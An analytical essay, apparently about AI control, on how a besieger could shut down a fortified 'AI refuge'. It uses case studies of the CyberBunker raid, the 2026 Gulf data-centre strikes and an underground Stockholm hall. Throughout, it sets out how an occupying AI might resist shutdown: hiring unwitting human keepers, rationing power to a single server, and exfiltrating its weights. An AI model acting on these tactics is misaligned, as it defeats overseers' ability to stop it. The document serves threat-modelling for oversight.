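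Filling the entrances of an AI refuge with concrete, like blocking them with rubble, would not stop an AI that still had power and cooling, and a data cable would keep working inside the concrete. The besieger would be wise to cut the power, cooling and data lines before pouring, because the concrete would bury the places where its engineers could reach them.

Filling the whole site would be slower. At the pace the Israeli military reported, a data hall and service tunnels totalling 50,000 cubic metres would take five months to fill. The wet concrete would short-circuit the servers as it reached them, but some sealed drives might survive in the hardened concrete with the weights still readable. The besieger could not count or test the drives without digging them out.

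## The CyberBunker raid of 2019, where police seized the keepers first

On the evening of 26 September 2019, more than 600 German police officers raided a former military bunker at Traben-Trarbach, a small town on the Mosel. The bunker held a data centre that rented servers to criminals. DatacenterDynamics reported that none of the suspects was inside. Officers arrested them at a local restaurant and in Schwalbach, a town outside Frankfurt.

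The raid resembled an attack on an AI refuge, although nobody was trying to stop an AI. The site was fortified and full of computers, and its operators had promised to keep those computers online whatever the authorities did.

### The bunker and its customers

The West German military built the bunker in the 1970s, and its weather service used the site until 2012, according to DatacenterDynamics' *German court convicts eight over illegal bulletproof data center*. Much of what we know about the later owners comes from BGH (2023), the appeal judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which sets out the trial court's findings. The bunker had five underground floors and more than 300 rooms, on a site of 13 hectares. *Traben-Trarbachs Bunker-Malheur* (2019), an article on a website about bunker history, quotes the sale notice, which listed four floors rather than five, and 5,526 square metres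 with emergency power, air conditioning and complete computer cabling. Iron doors, a fence and surveillance cameras protected the site, DW reported.

In June 2013 a Dutch foundation chaired by Herman-Johan Xennt bought the site. Xennt had already run a hosting business called CyberBunker from an old NATO bunker in the Netherlands. An accidental fire there in 2002 brought firefighters into the fortified site without a siege, and they found a drug laboratory among the web servers, according to Krebs on Security (2019).

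Customers ordered server space at Traben-Trarbach by email, without giving a name, and paid more than 90% of the rent in Bitcoin. CyberBunker said it would host anything except child pornography and terrorism. It promised to keep customers online "no matter what" and advertised protection from floods, nuclear bombs and governments. The staff left about 80% of complaints unread. One customer, Wall Street Market, became the world's second-largest online market for drugs and other illegal goods. The trial court counted 239,617 drug offences committed through it while CyberBunker hosted it.

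According to the BGH, the operators switched off a few customers after repeated complaints, but only because they feared that the company connecting the bunker to the internet would otherwise block some of their addresses or the whole site. That company could thus get servers switched off without armed force, even though years of complaints had failed.

### The investigation and the raid

Investigators began looking into the bunker in 2014 after a local tip. *Traben-Trarbachs Bunker-Malheur* reports that they spent nearly five years analysing data and five months planning how to storm it.

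The operators had some warning. Police had sent them enquiries about customers for years. After the authorities seized a server on 2 May 2019, six members of the group learned that Wall Street Market had been running on their machines. They carried on working until the raid nearly five months later.

The raiding force included GSG 9, the federal police's special operations unit. Other officers carried out searches in the Netherlands, Poland and Luxembourg. SecurityWeek's *Germany Cracks ‘Cyber Bunker’ Hosting Darknet Sites* reports seven arrests and 13 suspects, whereas DW says police arrested all 13 and kept seven in custody. Police seized about 200 servers, although some reports at the time suggested the site might hold 2,000.

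DatacenterDynamics does not say whether officers made the arrests before or after others entered the bunker, or why the suspects were at the restaurant. The police may have waited for them to go out or just been lucky. Either way, the officers who went underground did not have to deal with the suspects, who had the most reason to resist.

### Why the fortifications counted for little

Thick walls and iron doors delay an attacker, but the delay only helps if defenders use it to block a corridor, shoot, call for help or destroy what the attacker has come for. The servers at Traben-Trarbach could do none of these things. The emergency power did not help either, because the police were not waiting for the electricity to run out.

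The bunker was still hard to enter. Johannes Kunz, the regional criminal police chief, called it a huge success that his officers had got in at all, and said they had broken through both physical and digital protections. The fortifications probably explain much of the planning and the presence of GSG 9.

When an enquiry had earlier revealed that one server hosted a drug market, Xennt and his eldest son destroyed its disk so that investigators could not read it, and the police lost evidence. They might have destroyed more if they had been inside the bunker with an hour's warning of the raid. Someone besieging an AI refuge might be glad if the keepers destroyed the drives that held the weights, but would then find it harder to learn whether anyone had copied the weights first.

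The besieger also could not trust the keepers' claims about what they had destroyed. In November 2018, another member of the group answered an official enquiry about a drug market by falsely saying that the data had already been deleted, so that the market could keep running.

### The people who ran it

The BGH describes each of the eight people convicted, and they are a useful sample of the kinds of keepers a refuge might have.

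| Role at CyberBunker | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Xennt, who took all the strategic decisions | 5 years 9 months |
| Manager and second in command, who had started as a caretaker | 2 years 6 months |
| Xennt's eldest son, who set up servers and solved technical problems | 4 years 3 months |
| Another son, who looked after encrypted connections | 2 years 8 months |
| Technician for the internal network | 3 years |
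| Technician for customers' servers | 2 years 4 months |
| Xennt's partner, who kept track of payments | 3 years |
| Former intern, who left six months before the raid | 1 year, suspended |

They worked partly for money and partly because they believed in an internet beyond the state's reach. Xennt admitted only people who accepted that aim. Three of the others were his partner and his sons, and most of the staff lived on the site rent-free. A besieger might have expected such a group to be hard to split.

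Yet the manager confessed fully, and his confession became one of the main pieces of evidence against the others. He received a much shorter sentence than Xennt's eldest son, who ranked below him. The BGH does not say that the confession explains the difference, but German courts commonly count a confession in a defendant's favour.

The courts valued everything he received in pay, food and lodging over about five years at €55,330, or roughly €11,000 a year. A bribe worth ten years' income would have been about €110,000, much less than it probably cost to send 600 officers to storm the bunker. There is no sign that the police tried to bribe him, and he might have refused if he believed in the project.

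Losing a single keeper did much less damage. When the former intern left in March 2019, the others kept the servers running. The judges took this as evidence that the organisation did not depend on any one person. A defector could tell a besieger where the power cables ran or which doors the keepers used, but the besieger would have to remove most of the crew at about the same time to stop the work.

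### What an AI could hire

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) suggests that a rogue AI could hire people for labour and armed protection. The CyberBunker case makes it easy to believe that an AI could hire labour. The bunker's staff installed and repaired machines for customers whose names they did not know, and they preferred not to know what the machines were doing. Keepers hired in the same way might not realise they were working for an AI.

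The effect of armed protection is harder to judge from this case. *Traben-Trarbachs Bunker-Malheur* mentions guards patrolling the site, but the reports of the raid describe no resistance from them. Guards willing to shoot would have made the raid far more dangerous for the police.

Even so, an AI that hired people would take on human weaknesses that its hardware lacks. The keepers would suffer the shortages of any siege, and most would want to go home. They could also fear prison, and the police could arrest them when they went out to a restaurant.

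Bribery might not favour the besieger if the AI had money. In 2019, Wall Street Market's operators were taking €100,000 to €150,000 a month in commission, of which they paid €3,735 in rent. One month's commission would have covered the CyberBunker manager's pay and keep for at least nine years. An AI with that income could outbid a police force, but it could not offer the keepers immunity from prosecution or a shorter sentence.

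The besieger could also try to stop the keepers' pay. At CyberBunker, Xennt's partner reported customers who repeatedly failed to pay, and he had their servers switched off. Keepers who worked only for money might likewise switch off an AI that stopped paying, and the besieger would not need to enter the site. Those who served the AI out of conviction might keep working unpaid as long as they had food.

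Some keepers might stop if they knew what they were really maintaining. In December 2016 Xennt learned from a complaint that a customer was using his servers to control a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He switched those servers off at once. He may have feared for his internet connection, but he had promised to keep everyone online and still changed his mind about one customer. Telling the keepers early on would take a besieger little effort.

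A besieger that knows who the keepers are would do better to arrest them before setting up a visible cordon, while they still go out to shop, eat and see friends. Once troops or police surround the site, the keepers may lock themselves in. Arresting them would leave the site without maintenance, which even an idle bunker needs. In 2012 the German army expected to have to strip out the equipment at Traben-Trarbach to save it from damp if no buyer appeared.

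### Where the comparison fails

Xennt's group had reason to worry about the police, but did not expect them that evening. Keepers who had deliberately helped an AI to defy a shutdown would be more careful. They might move in permanently, bring supplies and take turns on watch, and the police could then wait a long time for them all to leave at once.

The bigger difference is that the servers at Traben-Trarbach had no AI on them that could react to the raid. An AI might notice that its technicians had stopped answering, or see strangers on the cameras. It could use the site's locks and alarms if they were on its network, warn the remaining keepers, or send its weights elsewhere. The besieger would have to cut the data links at the moment of the first arrest, or preferably just before it. In 2019, an hour's gap between the first arrest and cutting the links would probably have mattered much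 less.

CyberBunker's customers also had an advantage over its staff because they did not have to be in the bunker. The operators of one criminal forum regularly changed hosting companies, sometimes every day, and rented from CyberBunker for a total of only a few months. The raid could catch the staff and the machines, but not a customer who had already moved to another host.

The police had to be more careful with the hardware than a besieger of an AI refuge might be, because they wanted evidence from it. Under German law, a hosting company could be prosecuted for its customers' crimes only with proof that it knew about them. A besieger who only wanted to stop an AI could cut the power and accept some damage to the servers, but would still have to seize or destroy the drives.

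Prosecutors had the servers but won only part of their case. The trial opened in Trier in October 2020, and DW's *Dark web Cyberbunker trial breaks new ground* (2020) called it Germany's largest ever for cybercrime. In December 2021 the court convicted all eight defendants of belonging to a criminal organisation but acquitted them of being accessories to some 250,000 crimes committed through the websites, as Euronews' *German court convicts eight for operating illegal data centre in ex-military bunker* (2021) reported. The BGH upheld the acquittals in September 2023. An accessory must know the essentials of the particular crime, so it was not enough that the defendants thought their customers were probably committing crimes of some kind.

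This could limit the ability of police to arrest the keepers of an AI refuge. Police need an offence to justify an arrest, and a technician who did not know that an AI was using the site might not have committed one. The investigation at Traben-Trarbach took five years, and a government facing an AI outside its control might not have that long.

The Trier court also refused to confiscate much of the seized equipment, partly because the prosecutors' list described many items only in general terms, sometimes giving several the same description, and partly because nobody could establish who owned them. The BGH rejected these reasons and sent the question back to Trier, so four years after the raid the courts had still not settled whether the state could keep the equipment. If drives among that equipment had held the weights of a dangerous AI, returning them could have undone the operation. A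 besieger would need a numbered list of every drive from the first day and a clear legal power to destroy them.

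## The Gulf data centres struck in 2026

In March 2026 Iranian drones disabled data centres in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's business renting out computing power and storage over the internet. The sites were much larger than the one at Traben-Trarbach, where police had to break into a bunker to reach the servers. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, called the attack the first confirmed military strike on a cloud company of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

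Besiegers usually bombard their targets, and these strikes show what bombardment did to working data centres. However, nobody was besieging the sites, and no AI was resisting a shutdown.

### From the first fire to the September notices

The war began on 28 February. Iran responded to American and Israeli air strikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. AWS groups its data centres into regions, including one in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. Each region has at least three zones, each with its own buildings and power supply. Zones in the same region lie within 100 kilometres of one another, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026).

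At about 4:30 p.m. Gulf time on 1 March, something hit a data centre in one of the UAE zones and started a fire. In notices reproduced in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), Amazon at first mentioned only "objects". By 10 a.m. the next day a second UAE zone was failing, and one of the Bahrain zones also lost power. Amazon then confirmed that drones had struck two of its UAE sites directly and that another had come down near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. Press reports date all three strikes to 1 March, though the second UAE zone did not fail until the 2nd.

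Amazon expected the repairs to take at least a day, but more failures followed. *Trump helped build the Middle East’s AI ambitions* (Liu and Eadicicco, 2026) reports another disruption in Bahrain in late March. In April a second Bahrain zone failed, and the whole region went offline. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site and that Iranian state media called it destroyed, but Amazon's notices mention neither claim.

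*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes two further notices that Amazon posted on 15 September. The company said it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region. It was still working on the other two UAE zones, one of which had run normally in early March.

In late October, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that Amazon had still not restored its Bahrain region or parts of its UAE region. Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, which mirrors Amazon's status page, still listed both regions as down on 18 November. Amazon has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

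### Structure, power and water

Amazon said the strikes weakened the buildings and interrupted their electricity, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage in some places.

At the first UAE site, firefighters shut off the mains supply and the generators while they fought the fire. Amazon then had to wait for permission to switch the power back on, so the backup generators were no help that day, whether or not the strike had damaged them.

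The Czech article *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* (Centrum.cz) gives more detail from an internal Amazon document that Business Insider obtained. At the worst-hit site in Dubai, 14 racks (cabinets of servers) were out of action and the strike had affected another five. Water had leaked in and the cooling had failed. A large data centre holds hundreds of racks or more, so if those figures are complete, most of the machines were undamaged but had no safe power or cooling. But the document may date from the first days, before anyone had inspected the whole building. It also calls the hit on the second Dubai site indirect, whereas Amazon said publicly that drones had struck both sites directly.

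### Why the other zones could not take over

AWS designed each region to survive the loss of one zone. This works well against ordinary accidents, because a fire or a broken generator in one zone doesn't affect the others. Suppose each zone had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any given day. If the failures were independent, at least two of the three zones would fail on the same day about once in 900 years. In a war the failures are not independent, because the same attacker can hit several zones.

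Capacity also limits how many zones a region can lose. If any two zones must be able to carry the work of all three, each can normally run at no more than two-thirds of its capacity. If two zones then fail, the last one faces up to twice the work it can handle. In the UAE region, customers moved to the other two zones after the first failed, and Amazon warned of longer waits for new machines. After the second failed, customers could not start new machines anywhere in the region, although those already running in the third zone should have kept going.

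S3, Amazon's main storage service, keeps data in several zones and ran normally for about 17 hours after losing one. When the second zone failed, many attempts to read or save files failed too.

Other data was stored in only one zone. After an earlier power failure, AWS explained that it keeps several copies of its customers' virtual disks, all in the same zone. The copies protect against a broken drive but not against the loss of the zone. This probably accounts for some of the data that Amazon could not recover in the UAE.

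### Stopped, broken and lost

The strikes had three results. First, the servers in the affected zones stopped, within about half an hour at the first site. This result matters most to a besieger who wants to stop an AI from acting.

Second, the sites remained damaged for months. Amazon was still replacing equipment in the UAE when it posted the September notices, 198 days after the first strike, and it gave no date for reopening. According to Centrum.cz, the work included rebuilding and drying out the halls and replacing electrical and cooling systems. Renewed attacks interrupted the repairs in Bahrain, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made heavy parts slower and more expensive to deliver. Amazon reported that some customers' programs in the UAE region continued to run normally.

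Third, some customers permanently lost data. Amazon said it had "exhausted every option" for recovering what customers had left in Bahrain. But most had moved out before the second zone there failed in April, because Amazon had been telling them to leave since March. In the UAE, most customers restarted elsewhere from backups or data they could still copy.

The third result is unusual compared with the earlier AWS power failure, when fewer than one in 10,000 of the virtual disks in the zone failed to recover after the electricity came back. A power cut alone shuts down nearly everything but causes almost no permanent loss, and the lasting losses in the Gulf came from physical damage.

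### Bombarding an AI refuge

Bombardment would probably shut down a surface AI refuge, but perhaps less quickly than it shut down Amazon's sites. Firefighters in the UAE wanted the power off, and Amazon complied. Keepers loyal to the AI might leave the generators running during a fire. Servers well away from the flames could then keep working until smoke, water or heat reached equipment they depended on.

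Amazon's long repairs are also an uncertain guide to how long a refuge would stay out of action. Amazon must serve many customers reliably, so a building with half its cooling is of little use to it. An occupant might need only a few working racks, which its keepers might get running in days. But Amazon could not finish its repairs in six months, despite having plenty of money, skilled staff and a friendly government. A refuge inside a cordon would lack the outside contractors and deliveries that Amazon could call on. The besieger would need to watch for the first accelerators coming back on, which could happen long before the site was properly repaired.

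The permanent loss of data is the result least likely to carry over to an AI refuge. Customers' records are often large and always changing, so even a good backup is slightly out of date. EnterpriseAM, whose website ran on the damaged servers, moved to another AWS region and had to fill in missing material by hand from its office systems. An AI model's weights stay the same while it runs, so a backup of them stays current. They are also fairly small, since a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a single ordinary drive.

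A refuge could easily keep the same weights on many drives, and the besieger would have to destroy all of them, along with any copies held elsewhere. The AI might lose its records of recent work, but it could run again from any drive that was still readable.

It would also be hard to tell whether the bombardment had succeeded. Amazon's engineers wanted the data back, yet the company took six months to declare it lost. Amazon said only that it could not restore access, so some drives may have survived. To be sure that the weights were gone, a besieger would have to send people into the ruins to find the drives, and collapsed floors would make that harder than searching an intact building.

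Another drawback of bombing in stages is that it would give an occupant time to get its data out if its outside links still worked. Amazon's customers had weeks to do this between the two failures in Bahrain.

### The people who relied on the servers

The strikes affected many people who had nothing to do with the war. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* reported faults in the mobile apps and telephone services of several large banks, including Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank, but said nobody had established whether the damage to AWS caused them. Tom's Hardware reported disruptions at other businesses, including the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, two payment firms and the data company Snowflake.

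Most of the named companies recovered quickly. Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were back. EnterpriseAM reported within days that the food delivery company Talabat and the trading app Sarwa were working again. The disruption was temporary for companies with backups in another country, but those without them could lose their records permanently.

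These customers were much like civilians living around a stronghold. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked the Bahrain site because AWS did work for the US military there. AWS declined to comment. Sean Gorman, a contractor for the US Air Force, said that classified government work stays in sites used only by the United States, but that some contractors' data might have been affected. Even if the Guards were right about the military work, the law would still have required them to weigh the expected military advantage against the harm to civilians.

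A besieger of an AI refuge could face the same problem if the AI had taken over part of a commercial data centre. The centre might still be handling a hospital's appointments or a bank's payments, perhaps in the besieger's own country. A commander who had planned for an isolated hall of machines would then have to consider the thousands of civilians who rely on those services.

A besieger could warn a data centre's customers and let them leave, as it should let civilians leave a surrounded town. Amazon's customers left by copying their data over the network, but an AI inside could use the same connection to send out its weights. Russian officials searched the people evacuated from Azovstal. Outgoing data is much harder to search because it is often encrypted, and the besieger may have no way to tell a hospital's records from part of a model.

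The besieger could cut the connection and ask customers to restart from backups they already held elsewhere. Most of Amazon's UAE customers recovered from backups or from data they could still reach. Customers with no other copy would have to wait until the siege ended and the besieger could inspect the drives and return their files.

Bombing the site or cutting its power would interrupt those customers' services at once, but a power cut would spare nearly all their data, along with the weights. Cutting the power first would give the besieger time to separate the customers' drives from the occupant's, provided that nobody could restart the generators.

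### Moving the next data centres underground

The strikes have made Gulf governments reconsider where to put computers. The UAE had planned a five-gigawatt AI campus covering 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported in September that the project would probably become a network of sites around the country, some of them possibly underground. Reuters relied on anonymous sources and could not determine how close the government was to a final plan. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going ahead as planned and that it kept the details under review.

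NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* adds that officials were considering putting the most sensitive data, including military information, underground or inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat but has mountains in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Analysts told EnterpriseAM that building underground was among the most expensive ways to protect a data centre, far more expensive than nets or drone jammers. Cooling an underground hall is also a problem.

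Iran remains a threat. In October the speaker of its parliament warned governments and companies in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that he accused of helping Iran's enemies. An executive at Oracle, an American cloud company, told The National that the company was reluctant to say where all its new Gulf data centres were (*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

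Precautions against Iran could also make it harder to deal with an AI that took over one of these sites. Bombing would be much less effective against a hall inside a mountain, and besiegers would need several cordons if the AI were spread across several sites. The host government would presumably know where all the sites were, but an ally sent to help might not.

Other precautions would make it easier to move data out. In Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026), the consultant Jesse Marks proposed contracts that would let critical AI systems move to allied countries within minutes of an attack. Oracle's customers were discussing "digital embassies", which would let a government move its data to another country and keep legal control of it. Besiegers would need to find and disable any such arrangement before the first strike, because an attack might trigger the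 transfer.

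## An underground data hall cut off from the grid

A hall deep in rock would survive most of what hit Amazon's buildings in the Gulf, so a besieger would probably target its electricity and cooling. How long it could keep running would depend on its stored fuel and water and, above all, on how much power its computers drew.

### Pionen, under thirty metres of granite

Pionen is a working underground data centre in Stockholm. The Swedish internet provider Bahnhof opened it in 2008 in an old civil defence shelter, which *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) dates to 1943. It lies under 30 metres of granite, which the US Army would count as deep.

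Pingdom's *The world's most super-designed data center* describes an underground data hall where two diesel engines designed for submarines can generate 1.5 megawatts if the mains supply fails. The cooling equipment can remove 1.5 megawatts of heat, which matches the engines' output because nearly all the electricity ends up as heat.

Bahnhof's data hall has 30 metres of granite overhead, but it still has to send its heat outside. The company first considered using the rock for cooling. According to Alger's *The Art of the Data Center* (2012), it gave up the idea because it would have had to drill under several hundred homes, and the benefit would have lasted only until the servers had managed to "warm up the entire mountain". It chose outside air instead, with conventional cooling machinery to help. A ventilation shaft runs to the top of the hill and also supplies the staff with air to breathe.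 Some of the heat now warms homes through the city's district heating pipes, according to All Things Nordic's *Beneath Stockholm* (2026).

Pionen's 1.5-megawatt supply is tiny by AI standards. The campus planned for Abu Dhabi would draw five gigawatts, more than 3,000 times as much. When Alger wrote, Pionen's cabinets used an average of 5.7 kilowatts each, so the supply could run about 260 of them. A single rack of the newest AI servers can draw over 100 kilowatts, so about a dozen would use all of Pionen's power.

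Small underground AI sites may soon be more common. ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026) reports that two companies plan to bury AI data centres for the US military with a truck-mounted drilling rig. One module on offer draws 1.77 megawatts, slightly more than Pionen's engines can generate.

### How long the fuel lasts

A good diesel generator produces about 3.7 kilowatt-hours of electricity from a litre of fuel. Suppose a refuge has 100,000 litres, about three road tankers' worth. That is 370,000 kilowatt-hours, and dividing by the power the site draws gives the number of hours it can run:

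- At 10 megawatts, the fuel lasts 37 hours.
- At 1 megawatt, it lasts 370 hours, or about 15 days.
- At 10 kilowatts, it lasts 37,000 hours, or a little over four years.

One AI server uses roughly ten kilowatts, including cooling. It typically holds eight accelerators, and eight recent ones have enough combined memory to run a model with a trillion weights.

Commercial sites usually keep much less fuel than a siege would require, because they expect deliveries. The data centre company atNorth advertises enough fuel to run the generators at a Stockholm site for at least 34 hours. If an occupant could cut the load there to a hundredth, and the generators stayed equally efficient, 34 hours of fuel would last nearly five months.

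However, diesel generators are less efficient at low load. A one-megawatt generator burns perhaps 30 litres an hour with no load at all, so if it supplied a single server, it would use up 100,000 litres in less than five months instead of four years. Running a large diesel engine at very low load also leaves soot and unburnt fuel in the exhaust system, which can eventually damage the engine. The four-year figure is therefore possible only if the refuge also has a small generator or can run a large one in short bursts to charge batteries. Even then, three to three and a half years would be more realistic, because small generators produce less electricity per litre.

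The fuel would also age. Untreated diesel can cause trouble within a year, as water collects in the tank and microbes grow in it and clog the filters. Treatment and regular filtering make it last longer. If the engine needs fresh oil every 250 hours, 37,000 hours of running would require 148 oil changes, and a small engine would probably need a major overhaul or two as well. Without someone or something to do all this maintenance, the refuge's generators might fail long before the fuel ran out.

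The besieger would want to know how much fuel was in the tanks on the first day. Delivery records could give an upper limit, and the grid operator could say how much power the site normally used. From these, the besieger could estimate how long the site could run at full load, but only very roughly how long it could run at minimum load.

Diesel might not be the only source of power. CircleID's *The Kinetic Frontier*, an opinion piece written after the Gulf strikes, predicts that future AI sites will have small nuclear reactors so they no longer depend on the public grid. A reactor can run for years between refuellings, so cutting off supplies would achieve little. But reactors typically turn only about a third of their heat into electricity, so a one-megawatt hall would have to get rid of about three megawatts of heat in total. The besieger would also have to avoid causing a release of radiation.

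### How long the heat can stay inside

Heat can stop a data hall much sooner than lack of fuel. Take a hall containing 1,000 cubic metres of air, with servers producing one megawatt, and suppose all the cooling stops. The air weighs about 1,200 kilograms, and warming a kilogram by one degree takes about one kilojoule. To warm all of it by 20°C therefore takes:

1,200 × 1 × 20 = 24,000 kilojoules.

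One megawatt is 1,000 kilojoules a second, so the air would be 20°C warmer in 24 seconds.

A real hall heats up more slowly, because the racks and servers absorb heat too. At Pionen's average of 5.7 kilowatts a cabinet, one megawatt means about 175 cabinets, which might weigh 100 tonnes. Metal takes about half as much heat per kilogram as air, so warming the cabinets by 20°C would take some 17 minutes. Eight or nine modern AI racks would give off the same megawatt of heat but weigh perhaps 12 tonnes, so they would warm by 20°C in about two minutes. The chips would get too hot sooner, because the heat starts in them and takes time to spread.

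A tank of water would give the site more time before it overheated. Warming 1,000 cubic metres of water, less than half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool, by 25°C would absorb about 105 million kilojoules, or 29 hours of heat at one megawatt. If the site let the water evaporate, the same tank could absorb one megawatt for about four weeks, but the vapour would need a vent, and a besieger who found it could block it.

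The surrounding rock would help least with cooling when the servers are under the heaviest load. In a year, Pionen's 1.5 megawatts would produce enough heat to warm a cube of granite 100 metres on each side by 20°C. But heat moves only several metres through granite in that time, so the rock nearest the hall would become hot while the rest of the hill stayed cool. This supports Bahnhof's decision and counts against CircleID's claim that stable underground temperatures would offset the immense cooling demands of new AI sites.

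At very low power, however, bare rock may be enough to cool the hall. A hall of 1,000 cubic metres has roughly 700 square metres of walls, floor and ceiling. If these surfaces stayed 20°C warmer than the surrounding granite, the rock would still be absorbing about 10 kilowatts of heat after a year. One server could therefore keep running in a sealed hall that would overheat within minutes at full load. The server's generator would still need air and an exhaust outlet, and would give off more heat than the server.

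| Load | AI servers, roughly | 100,000 litres of diesel | 1,000 cubic metres of water, warming by 25°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | 1,000 | 37 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 megawatt | 100 | 15 days | 29 hours |
| 10 kilowatts | 1 | 4 years, before losses | 4 months |

### Whether a very large site could go underground

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that countries would sabotage a rival that was close to building an AI far more capable than people. Their argument depends partly on data centres staying exposed to attack. They claim that burying a large data centre takes three to five times as long as building it on the surface, and that a buried one is extremely costly to build and cool.

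In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney suggest that a sufficiently motivated military project could use hardened or concealed data centres underground. They do not estimate the cost. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to several critics and repeat that the most advanced AI needs data centres too large and "heat-emitting" to put underground easily. They add that a country that tried to protect its sites would fall behind in the race.

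Larry Hall, who owns an American bunker company, gave a much lower estimate of the delay. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), he said an underground data centre would take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. He put the price at over $2,000 per square foot, about twice that of a surface building. But Hall sells bunkers, most of his clients want small ones, and his figure for a large shelter leaves out energy, cooling and servers. His estimate probably applies better to sites like Pionen than to a campus that uses gigawatts.

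Using an old mine or shelter saves much of the expense. Hall's firm had priced an existing bunker of 54,000 square feet at $45 million, or about $830 per square foot. But Fadilpasic (2026) points out in *There's A Big Problem With Building Data Centers Underground* that few such places are near a suitable power supply. Enlarging them also means more drilling or blasting. At Pionen, an existing shelter, Bahnhof still had to blast out 4,000 cubic metres of rock. The project took about two and a half years, roughly twice as long as the company had expected.

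Cooling would probably be a bigger obstacle than digging, because newer racks fit more computing into the same space but still have to shed all their heat. If outside air moved at 10 metres a second and warmed by 20°C, Pionen's 1.5 megawatts would need an intake shaft less than three metres across. A one-gigawatt site would need a shaft about 73 metres across, and another of similar size to let the hot air out. If the gigawatt site used water that warmed by 10°C instead, it would need 24 cubic metres a second, the flow of a small river.

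On these figures, Hendrycks and his colleagues seem right that very large sites are hard to bury, although a government willing to pay might still do it. It would have trouble hiding the shafts or the river, and a besieger could attack them without getting through the rock. But the dispute is about sites for developing the most advanced AI. Running a finished model takes far less computing, and Pionen shows that a company can build an underground hall big enough for that. The Emirati officials considering underground sites may face the same choice between a few small halls and one very expensive one.

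### Cutting the power, the cooling or both

If the besieger cut only the grid connection, batteries would power the servers for a few minutes while the generators started. The occupant might lose no work. It would know that somebody had cut the power, and it could start saving fuel immediately. The besieger would have to wait for the fuel to run out, which could take days or years.

Cutting the cooling works faster than cutting the power. Even with 15 days' diesel, a refuge with no water or other reserve of cooling would have to shut down most of its servers within minutes. The besieger might block an air shaft, close a water pipe or damage the fans and cooling towers on the surface. If the refuge sent its heat to a district heating network, the network's operator could close the connection without sending anyone near the site. But most sites have some backup cooling, so the besieger would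 need to find every route by which heat could leave.

If the cooling failed, the AI could shut down most of its accelerators before they overheated and keep running the few whose heat the tank or the rock could absorb. To stop those too, the besieger would have to cut off the generators' fuel or air, and find and disable any other source of power.

A besieger therefore has reason to cut the grid and the cooling at the same time. Losing the cooling would force the occupant down to a small load, and losing the grid would make even that load use up fuel. If the besieger cut the grid first and took a week to find the cooling shafts, an occupant with enough fuel could run at full power for that week and do whatever it thought most urgent before the servers went off.

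At Pionen, both the staff and the machines need outside air, and an AI refuge might be built the same way. A besieger who blocked the air shaft to overheat the servers could suffocate people who had taken no part in the defence. Closing a separate water loop would not suffocate anyone, so a besieger who can do either should close the loop, and should get the staff out before touching anything that supplies them with air.

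### Rationing by a factor of a thousand

The defenders of the Adzhimushkay quarries eventually lived on about a quarter of the food they needed, and they grew steadily weaker. They could not have survived on a thousandth of it, or gone without food from June to October. They could cut their use of air and water even less. A besieger can therefore estimate how long a human garrison can hold out from its size and its stores.

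An occupant can cut its power needs from 10 megawatts to 10 kilowatts by switching off 999 of its 1,000 servers. The remaining server works as well as before, and being off does not damage the others. If power and cooling return, the occupant can restart them and regain full capacity the same day, minus any servers that fail to restart.

The occupant would get much less done on one server. A job that kept 1,000 servers busy for a day would take one server nearly three years. The occupant could still think about a single problem at its normal speed, because the model runs on one server either way, but it could pursue only one or a few lines of work at a time instead of thousands.

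The occupant could save still more fuel by running only some of the time. At one hour a day and 10 kilowatts, it would use less than three litres a day, so 100,000 litres would be enough for about a century. The fuel would spoil and the engine would probably fail long before then, so the fuel supply would no longer be the limit. Without power, the occupant is suspended and can't decide to wake up, so a keeper would have to switch it on, or a timer or another simple device would have to stay powered to do it.

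The besieger can therefore conclude very little from silence. If the lights on the surface go out and the fans stop on the fifteenth day, the fuel may be gone, or the occupant may have kept most of it and shut down nearly everything. The heat would also be hard to detect. One server and its cooling give off about as much heat as a hundred people sitting still, and the rock could absorb most of it. The generator would be easier to detect, since it makes noise and its exhaust has to come out somewhere. A besieger who heard it run for an hour every few days would know that the siege was not over.

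### Whether one server still matters

A refuge reduced to a single server could do very little heavy computing. Training a new AI as capable as today's best takes a vast number of accelerators working for months. A run that occupied 20,000 accelerators for three months would take a server with eight of them 625 years. The AI in the refuge could not improve itself by training a successor, or run the thousands of copies it might need to manage a large operation.

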